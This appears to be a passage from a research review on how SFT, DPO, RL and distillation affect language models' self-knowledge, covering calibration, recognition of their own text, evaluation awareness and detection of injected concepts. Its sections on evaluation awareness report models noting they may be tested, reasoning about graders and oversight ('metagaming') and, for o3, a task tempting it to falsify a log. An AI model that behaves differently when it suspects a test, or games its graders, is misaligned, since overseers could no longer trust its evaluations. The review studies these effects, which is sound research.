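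The way training scores the target also matters, since the first two rows use the same verdicts. RL can teach probabilities too when it uses RLCR's reward, so this is not a fixed difference between supervised training and RL.

Ordinary reasoning RL has no confidence target, so on this evidence an RL-trained model should be only slightly better at reporting its confidence than a distilled model of equal ability. This fits the average AUROC gain of less than 0.01 in the matched comparisons of released models. It also means a developer could probably give a distilled model well-calibrated confidence without RL, by sampling its attempts and training it on the results.

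These studies leave open how much of the improvement comes from the model's knowledge of itself. A model's success rate on a question also depends on how hard that question is for models in general. A direct test would train two copies of a student, one on its own success rates and one on those of a different model with the same overall accuracy. If both copies became equally good at predicting their own errors, the training would have taught them to recognise hard questions. If the first copy did better, that would show it had learned something specific to itself.

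## Recognising its own text and recognising a test, stage by stage

A confidence target trains a model to report something about itself, but some forms of self-modeling appear without any such target. Researchers have tracked two of them through the training of Olmo 3 by testing whether the model processes its own text differently from other text and whether it registers that a prompt is a test. Both become clearly stronger in the supervised stage, when the model imitates other models' answers. RL then increases some measures of each, but it is uncertain whether this happens because the model practises on its own attempts.

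### What successive checkpoints can show

Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from successive training stages of one model removes many of the differences between released models, because the architecture, size and pretraining stay the same. The accuracy of the Olmo 3 Think models also changes little after SFT, so greater skill is unlikely to explain a large change in recognition at later stages.

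The stages still differ in data as well as method, and each starts from the model the previous one produced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the order matters. They took survey questions on which two groups of people disagree, trained base models on the groups' answers mixed in known proportions, and measured how much each model exaggerated the majority view in its data. Models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO exaggerated it least, and the exaggeration was stronger when GRPO came before DPO.

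Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the models so confident that most of their samples in the later GRPO stage gave the same answer, which left the models little to learn from. The released Olmo 3 models also had DPO before RL, so a change in their last stage shows how RL affects a model that DPO has already altered. RL might affect a base model differently.

A self-knowledge score may also rise during RL for reasons unrelated to self-modeling. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how sensitive the Olmo 3 checkpoints are to incoherent descriptions of an analysis. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 after RL and 0.61 after a longer run of RL. If a self-knowledge score shows the same pattern, RL may simply have made the model read more carefully.

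### From simulating to acting

G. and Lindsey start from the idea that a pretrained model is a simulator, which can continue the words of any character in its training data without being that character. They propose that post-training moves the model from simulating the assistant to "enaction", where the model's internal states determine what the assistant will do. Such a model should treat its own text differently from other text and commit to a plan before it starts writing.

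They measure the first effect with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is measured in nats. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while a 99% chance of one token and a 1% chance of another gives 0.06.

Some of the largest reported differences have several causes. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but the two kinds of text differ in subject and format as well as in who wrote them. A cross-model test isolates authorship better. Five instruct models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", and each model then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's position. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's text were just easier to predict in general, all five models would have had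 their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had about the same entropy on text from its instruct version as on text from another model.

The effect also held when all five models were instructed to write as a pirate or a scientist. Each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default assistant, which fits the idea that post-training gives that character a special status.

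The difference between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from almost none at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The exact curve is uncertain because there were only two or three models at each size, from different families. The matched pair built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suits a test of stated confidence well, but probably neither model would recognise its own text, so a null result there would be weak evidence about RL.

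### Own-text recognition in Olmo 3

G. and Lindsey then tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each read its own answers and those of the five other models, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and as plain text:

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
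| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After RL | Somewhat larger difference | Larger difference, with the greatest widening here |

SFT produces recognition that depends on the assistant's role, DPO extends it to other positions, and RL strengthens it. Since neither SFT nor DPO trained Olmo 3 on its own output, G. and Lindsey conclude that recognition does not require on-policy training. They add that on-policy RL could produce a kind of recognition they did not measure.

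G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO's contrast between better and worse answers may explain why the model can recognise its own text outside the assistant's role. But DPO also added more post-training, and a longer SFT stage might have had the same effect.

The SFT step needs another control. The checkpoints probably come from the Think model, since the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model belongs to the later Olmo 3.1 release. If so, SFT trained the model mostly on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and neither was among the five comparison models. The model may have had low entropy on its own answers because they resembled those two models' answers.

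That resemblance can be strong. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidate teachers for all seven distilled models tested, though it failed when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. The resemblance also persists after RL. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) applies a similar test to twelve public models made by training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models further. The test traced all twelve to R1, even though ten of them had reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 text.

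A distilled model's "own text" is therefore partly its teacher's. One could test whether this matters by giving the SFT checkpoint R1's answers to the same 20 questions. If its entropy is as low on those as on its own answers, the original test detected a familiar style, and G. and Lindsey's result would be little evidence about self-recognition at that stage.

### Whether sharpening explains the RL step

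RL tends to sharpen a model's output distribution, which lowers entropy whether or not the model recognises anything. If RL lowered entropy by the same proportion on all text, it would narrow the gap G. and Lindsey measured between the model's own text and other text, but in Olmo 3 that gap grew. For example, if a model's entropy were 0.3 nats on its own text and 0.6 on other text, halving both would reduce the gap from 0.3 to 0.15.

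But the gap could widen if RL sharpens the model's predictions more on its own text than on other text. RL raises the probability of tokens the model already tends to write, and its own text consists of those tokens. If entropy fell to 0.1 on the model's own text and only to 0.5 on other text, the gap would grow to 0.4 without the model getting any better at telling who wrote what.

G. and Lindsey's account of the mechanism makes this more plausible. The surprise of a token is *S* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. They added single tokens to a fixed text and found that the proportional change in entropy at the next step follows roughly a straight line:

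$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A token more surprising than expected raises entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. The slope *a* was similar in the base and instruct models. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise, its entropy rose, so the model's internal record of surprise is at least one cause of these changes in entropy.

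This mechanism responds to how well a text fits the model's predictions. Even the base model's entropy fell steadily as it wrote at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. A model sharpened by RL writes similarly predictable text at ordinary temperatures. Each checkpoint read its own answers, while the comparison answers stayed the same, so the wider gap after RL may come from a change in what the model writes rather than in how it reads.

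Without two further controls, the modest widening of the gap after RL is weak evidence that on-policy training improves self-recognition. First, the DPO and RL checkpoints could read each other's answers. If each has lower entropy on its own answers than on the other's, more predictable writing after RL cannot be the whole explanation. Second, researchers could train a copy with random rewards. G. and Lindsey cite work showing that clipping, a limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, can lower entropy even when the rewards are random. If random rewards widened the gap as much as real ones, feedback on the model's own results could not be the cause.

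### Reporting inserted text

A model may also be able to identify when someone else wrote part of its reply. G. and Lindsey studied this with prefilling, which means placing words at the start of a model's response before it begins to write. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct seems to choose a topic before writing its first word. Over 50 attempts at each open request, its topics varied far less than the base model's. When the reply was made to start with "Haggis is", the rest of it also had higher entropy after the open request than after the request for haggis. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request.

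The researchers told the model that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked it, after it answered, whether its answer had been prefilled. To find what this judgment depends on, they edited the model's stored keys and values, which are results of earlier processing that it uses when writing later tokens. When the model had freely chosen a food in response to the open request, they replaced the stored information about that request with information from the request for haggis. The model then reported that someone had inserted the answer it had chosen itself. The edit caused this mistake in all eight subjects they tried, though its timing mattered in some.

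The reverse edit made the model miss real prefills. In five subjects where the model reliably noticed them, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the edit. Replacing the stored information to match the inserted topic reduced it to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The edit worked even after the reply was complete, so the model appears to compare its stored intention with its answer only when it is about to give a verdict.

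The part of the edit that changed the model's representations of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict by itself, while the rest of the edit reproduced the full change. If the verdict used the same signal as the entropy effect, the first part should have been enough to reverse it. The model's lower entropy on its own text and its accurate report about that text therefore come from different processes. The Olmo 3 results concern only entropy, so they don't show which stage teaches a model to report inserted text.

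Larger commercial models show a similar separation in their behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as choosing between independent and blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never wrongly flagged its own text. Across eight models, how accurately a model identified insertions was almost unrelated to how often it returned to its original preference (correlation 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their original choice.

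Even a correct report may rest on superficial evidence. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own.

### Representing a test and mentioning it

Evaluation awareness can also be measured in several ways. Researchers can check whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, whether the model classifies the prompts correctly when asked, and whether it mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats correct classification as a capability and unprompted mention as a propensity, and measures only the capability.

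Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied activations and unprompted remarks at each stage of Olmo 3's training. To build a probe, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the differences in activations within the pairs to get a direction. They then tested whether a prompt's position along this direction separated real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

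The probe already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. It separated them better after SFT, and its performance changed little after that. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) warn in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that fitting a probe once and refitting it at every checkpoint can lead to different conclusions about training. The choice hardly matters here after SFT, because the probe directions from the three later checkpoints were almost identical (cosine similarities of at least 0.998). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, so the representation changed during SFT and barely changed during RL.

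For unprompted remarks, Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs from each checkpoint on MASK questions. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored them from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically). The shares with any score above 0 were:

| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
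| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After RL | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The final rise at 32 billion parameters is larger than chance would easily produce, even counting the three outputs for each question as one. At 7 billion, the rate after RL is slightly below the rate after SFT. RL may have an effect only in larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish that.

Nearly all of these outputs scored 1 ("weak or ambiguous"). Only four of the 3,000 outputs from the final 32-billion-parameter model scored 2 or 3, compared with 16 from its base model. The rise during RL therefore consists of vague hints. The jump at SFT is also hard to interpret, because the base models answered directly while the later checkpoints wrote out reasoning, which gives a model more room for such remarks.

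The probe and the remarks barely agree on individual prompts. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model studied, and in most models a random direction correlated with the remarks just as well. Pushing activations towards the test side of the probe did increase the remarks. This effect grew with training at 7 billion parameters but was strongest in the base model at 32 billion, so it doesn't change consistently across the stages either.

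In tasks unrelated to the self, RL can change what a model writes without changing the underlying information. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model during long addition. The probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after SFT and after RL, but the reasoning written after RL led to more correct answers, even when it was given to other checkpoints. An increase in mentions of testing after RL could likewise come from a change in the model's written reasoning.

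Separating test prompts from ordinary ones doesn't require self-knowledge either. The benchmark questions and the ChatGPT conversations differ in topic, style and length, and a base model has seen plenty of both kinds of text. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make it unlikely that the probe detects style, but the test set still contains those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much format can matter when models classify prompts themselves. Gemma 2 9B Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on a standard set of conversations to 0.508, close to chance, on prompts where benchmark-style formatting no longer indicated a test.

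Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models on the standard set. The best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, which is consistent with the large effect of SFT in Olmo 3. They also report no reliable gain from reasoning, but they tested this by switching thinking mode on and off in the same Qwen3 models. This shows whether reasoning helps a finished model classify prompts, not what reasoning training does.

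### Longer RL and evaluation awareness

The two versions of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model allow a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in the length of the RL stage. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites a finding that references to being tested appear about twice as often in the output of the version with longer RL. Bharadwaj and Kirk sampled eight responses to each of 444 harmful requests at checkpoints throughout training, and used a judge model to mark any reasoning in which the possibility of a test came up.

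Such remarks became common during SFT, dropped sharply at DPO and rose again during RL. They increased by about half on average between the first and last RL checkpoints, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the most realistic of the five sets of requests.

Imitation can explain the SFT increase. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses that the model learned to imitate mention a possible test. A student model can copy this habit just as it can copy a confident tone, so imitation alone can make a distilled model appear aware of its situation.

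The drop at DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that the preferred answers, from Qwen3-32B, mention testing less often than R1's do (8%). But the rejected answers, from Qwen3-0.6B, mention it in only 1.6% of cases, so on this feature alone, DPO should have made these remarks more common. Some other difference between the two sets of answers probably caused the drop. Heidari and colleagues found no drop at 32 billion parameters, although they used different prompts and stopped each output after 1,024 tokens. DPO may reduce these remarks only for harmful requests.

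The rise during RL is better evidence for the first hypothesis, since the model was learning from its own attempts and no longer copying R1's text. But RL may have strengthened a habit the model picked up in SFT. If reasoning that mentioned a test led to a rewarded answer more often, RL would reinforce mentioning one, whether or not the remark was true. All 444 prompts came from benchmarks, so a model that became more likely to call any harmful request a test would show the same increase as one that became better at recognising tests.

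In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported a larger increase over part of o3's RL on capabilities, before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL contained no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model was not calling every test an alignment test.

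In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. But o3 was also becoming more capable during this RL, so the result does not show whether the increase came from practice on its own output or from greater competence.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. They suggest it is broadly useful for getting high rewards. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* supports this with a test in which hints about reward conflicted with direct instructions. The model increasingly favoured the hints over the course of capability RL. RL may therefore teach a model about its graders. This is knowledge of its situation, and the model could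 gain it without learning about its own abilities or internal states.

The reasoning is also often wrong or confused. The model sometimes used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and a model can correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards. Training after capability RL changed the rates of metagaming in different directions:

| Test | After capability RL | Released o3 |
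|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Recording values honestly in a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when high scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the sharp fall in the second row means that the model stopped reasoning this way or that it stopped writing such reasoning down.

Evidence from Anthropic's models is less specific about the cause. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites the company's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which verbalised evaluation awareness rose over training and ended near the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models were trained differently. This suggests that different training procedures can produce similar behaviour, but it does not show how much RL contributed.

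### Evaluation awareness in distilled models

Released distilled models mention testing even without any RL of their own. Nayan and colleagues gave DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as real and as hypothetical. The model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 1.7% of the real versions and 3.9% of the hypothetical versions. It also refused outright less often when the task was hypothetical (10.7% against 16.5%), so the framing affected its behaviour as well as its reasoning.

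Removing every mention of testing from the teacher's traces might not stop a student from picking up the teacher's evaluation awareness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, students picked up their teachers' political and social preferences from training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. It is unknown whether evaluation awareness spreads in the same way, but if it does, a student trained on filtered traces could still seem to have developed it on its own.

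RL-only models offer a better way to separate the two sources. The Allen Institute has released checkpoints of one, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with RL on programming. Its pretraining included some reasoning traces, so researchers would need to test the base model first. If the model then mentioned being tested more often as RL progressed, and the increase was larger on tests than on comparable requests from real users, it would have learned something about its situation that it could not have copied from a teacher during post-training.

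## Detecting concepts injected into a model's activations

A distilled model can copy remarks about being tested from its teacher's traces, but not a correct answer about what an experimenter has just done to its activations, because the text it reads is the same whether or not the experimenter has intervened. Injection tests therefore come closer than most other tests to measuring a model's access to its own internal states. The Olmo models begin to succeed on these tests when training contrasts better answers with worse ones, even if they write none of those answers themselves.

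### How the test works

The test begins with a direction for a concept. In Lindsey's procedure, which later studies follow closely, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words leaves a vector *v* for bread. In a new conversation, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at that layer:

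$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Models often fail to detect an injected concept if the strength α is too low, and if it is too high, the concept can dominate the reply. For instance, after a strong injection of "dust", Claude Opus 4.1 reported a faint speck of dust.

The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. Another model judges the replies. A coherent claim to detect something counts as a hit if the researcher injected a thought and a false alarm if not.

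Naming the concept is less informative than answering "yes", because adding the bread vector makes a model more likely to mention bread whether or not it notices anything unusual. To answer "yes" for the right reason, the model has to register that its internal state doesn't fit the conversation. But a model may say "yes" indiscriminately. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study that Lindsey co-wrote, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of injected trials and 42% of control trials. The main score is therefore hits minus false alarms.

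### Post-training in the Claude models

The 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is more impressive because they gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the injections did not make it answer "yes" more often. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

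Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested, but capability did not predict the ranking of the others well. Post-training had a clearer influence. None of the base models scored above zero once false alarms were subtracted. Some older Claude models tended to refuse the exercise, and versions post-trained to minimise refusals did better. The same kind of post-training caused many false alarms in some other models. The Claude models differ in too many ways to tell which part of post-training is responsible.

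### Contrast works and imitation does not

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested public checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base and SFT checkpoints often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT. After DPO, false alarms almost disappeared and the difference rose to +9.8 points.

Greater competence could explain the change, because these are checkpoints of the fast-improving Instruct model. The team therefore trained copies of the SFT checkpoint on the same 5,000 preference pairs and varied only the method. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the DPO loss is:

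$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Changing parts of this procedure shows which of them matter:

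| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Hits minus false alarms (points) | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
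| Imitating them with a penalty for moving far from the start | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |

The models trained by DPO and by imitation saw the same preferred answers, so exposure to good text cannot explain the difference between them. The preference labels also have to be correct, since random labels removed nearly all of the benefit and reversed labels did harm. Supervised training beforehand is unnecessary, because applying DPO directly to the base model gave +8.4.

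The subject matter made little difference. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, training on mathematics alone gave +7.8, and leaving out any one of eight subjects still gave at least +8.3. Improved mathematical ability is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but ruling out competence as an explanation would require testing each copy's accuracy.

DPO uses none of the model's own text, so contrast is enough to produce a positive score without the other two ingredients of on-policy RL, which are the model's own samples and feedback on its own outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs practice on its own output to gain this kind of self-knowledge. It also suggests that distilled models might instead lack it because ordinary distillation contains no contrast.

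But the effect is modest and depends on the settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the score to −0.3. On the Gemma base model, the best DPO run reached only +4.6, while Google's instruct model scored +38.2. Google's post-training must include something important that the team did not reproduce.

The last column of the table also favours contrastive training less than the first does. The model trained to imitate the preferred answers detected and named 4.6% of injected concepts, compared with 3.5% for the released DPO checkpoint. The gap between imitation and contrastive training comes largely from false alarms.

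### Better detection or more caution

The negative scores need an explanation, because a model that noticed nothing should score about zero. One likely cause is that the judge counts an incoherent reply as "no", so injections that garble the reply reduce hits but not false alarms. If so, DPO could raise the score just by making the model less likely to say "yes".

A model's score can change with its threshold for saying "yes", even when its internal information stays the same. Suppose an internal signal averages 0 on control trials and 2 on injected trials, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and a fifth of the replies on injected trials are garbled. If the model says "yes" whenever the signal is above −1.3, its false alarm rate is 90% and its hit rate is 80%, for a score of −10. If it says "yes" only above 3.1, the rates are 0.1% and 11%, for a score of +11.

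A related experiment in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The researchers disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences, either by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B already did better than chance, and every later checkpoint was over 95% accurate.

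When shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, the base model answered at chance. After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO made "yes" less common overall, even for questions with no right answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. RL made "yes" slightly rarer still. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model more cautious without making it less sensitive.

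This is also the clearest evidence on what the RL stage adds. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* plots results for the final Olmo checkpoint but doesn't give the numbers, and it identifies DPO as the stage where the ability first appears. But random disturbances may not work like concept vectors, so the SFT model's sensitivity to random disturbances does not prove that it was sensitive to concept vectors.

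The mechanism in Gemma 3 27B suggests that caution is only part of the explanation. Using transcoders, which are trained approximations that split a layer's computation into simpler features, the team found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Many earlier features, called evidence carriers, each respond to certain kinds of injection and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Resetting the gates to their normal values on injected trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into control trials produced false reports in up to 25% of them. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network.

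The gates responded much more weakly to injection in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to develop a default "no" that an unusual internal state can switch off. If nothing could switch it off, the default would eliminate correct detections as well as false alarms.

A test without yes-or-no answers could show how much DPO adds beyond caution. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or nowhere, and ask the model to name the position. Average scores were 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% by chance. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the team kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and Llama wrongly named a position in 37% of trials without an injection. If Olmo's SFT checkpoint did as well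 on this task as its DPO checkpoint, DPO would mainly have changed the model's willingness to report.

### Learned denial of inner states

Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. This training may lead a model to answer "no" even when its activations show that something is wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by removing the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, but removing a random direction of the same size gave little or no benefit. The team also used DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having something like inner states and the rejected one denied it. This usually increased detection with few false alarms. Training on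 emotional language instead produced many false alarms, so a more expressive style does not explain the gain.

Other models also show signs of detecting injections they don't report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examined trials where two very large models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

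However, an intervention that makes a model report more injections may not be uncovering a hidden ability to detect them. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added a fixed direction to a vision-language model that had reported no injections. With one prompt, the model reported 80% of them and correctly named about 39%. With another prompt and the same direction, it gave false alarms on 83% of control trials.

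Learned denial is a serious problem for comparing distilled and RL-trained models. A distilled model may copy its teacher's denials as well as the teacher's reasoning, and then score poorly even if its activations contain as much information about the injected concept as an RL-trained model's. Comparing the models with the refusal direction removed, or on the ten-position task, would reduce this risk.

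### Whether noticing an anomaly counts

The opposite worry is that injection makes models agreeable, and it does in Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the probability of "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as for the question about injection. A positive result on the yes-or-no test is therefore weak evidence of detection in models of this size, which include most of the small distilled models.

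Larger models do better, but they still say yes to some implausible questions. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at one of the settings that worked best for Qwen3-235B, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29% of injected trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result. The ten-position task avoids this problem because "yes" is not one of the options.

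Even a real detection may give the model very little information about the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that the injected vector then pushes them towards the right word on some trials.

Singh and colleagues asked whether models can at least tell that the change came from inside them rather than from the prompt. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. Because the only other option was "nothing happened", that could be a reasonable answer, so in a second version the researchers also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still did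 little better than chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change and the model could not have inferred that change from the text. The dispute is partly about definitions. In the broad sense of self-modeling, a model that detects a disturbance in its activations has some information about its internal state. But the results give no reason to think it could also report on its ordinary reasoning, such as whether it guessed an answer or worked it out.

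### Reasoning RL and distilled models

GRPO also contrasts better and worse outputs, so if contrast is what matters, reasoning RL should have a similar effect to DPO. Reasoning RL mostly covers mathematics and programming, but this should not prevent the effect, since DPO on either subject alone improved Olmo's score by about 20 points.

However, GRPO would probably have a weaker effect because it compares attempts from the same model, which may differ much less than the answers in a preference pair. It also contrasts only correct and incorrect answers, while preference pairs can differ in many other ways. The Olmo checkpoints don't isolate the effect of RL because their RL stage came after DPO. A direct test would apply GRPO to the SFT checkpoint and compare the result with the DPO copies.

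No study appears to have run the injection test on DeepSeek's distilled models, or on a distilled and an RL-trained model matched for ability. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, which both had reasoning RL, can detect injections. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, can too, so detection does not require reasoning RL.

The closest comparison is between Qwen3-14B, whose training included on-policy distillation, and the RL-trained Qwen3-32B. In Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments, both models could locate a disturbed sentence perfectly, but only the 32B model became steadily better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger. The difference in model size could easily explain this result, and neither model wrote any reasoning before answering.

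Written reasoning may not help models much in detecting injected concepts. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models were poor at noticing edits to their own reasoning, and no better than at noticing edits to another model's. The test involved text rather than activations, but its results don't suggest that long reasoning makes a model familiar with its own thinking.

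DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model would be a good one to test because it started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is closely related to the Llama model that detects injections. If the distilled model had lost this ability, imitation would be the likely cause. The distilled Qwen models started from base models, so going by the Olmo results, they should give many false alarms.

Supervised training can teach a model to detect injected concepts when the training text is about the injection itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a single added vector in Gemma 3 27B on correct reports of whether a concept had been injected and which one. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 points with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to report injections, and the skill carried over to concepts it had not trained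 on. As with stated confidence, a developer could probably give a distilled model this ability without RL by training it on correct reports about itself.

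## Predicting and describing its own behaviour

In ordinary use, whether a model can predict its own behaviour, such as which answer it will give or what would change that answer, matters more than whether it can detect the artificial internal changes used in injection tests. Models often predict their own behaviour better than other models can, and supervised training can bring out this ability. No published study appears to have compared this ability in distilled and RL-trained reasoning models.

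### A model against an outside observer

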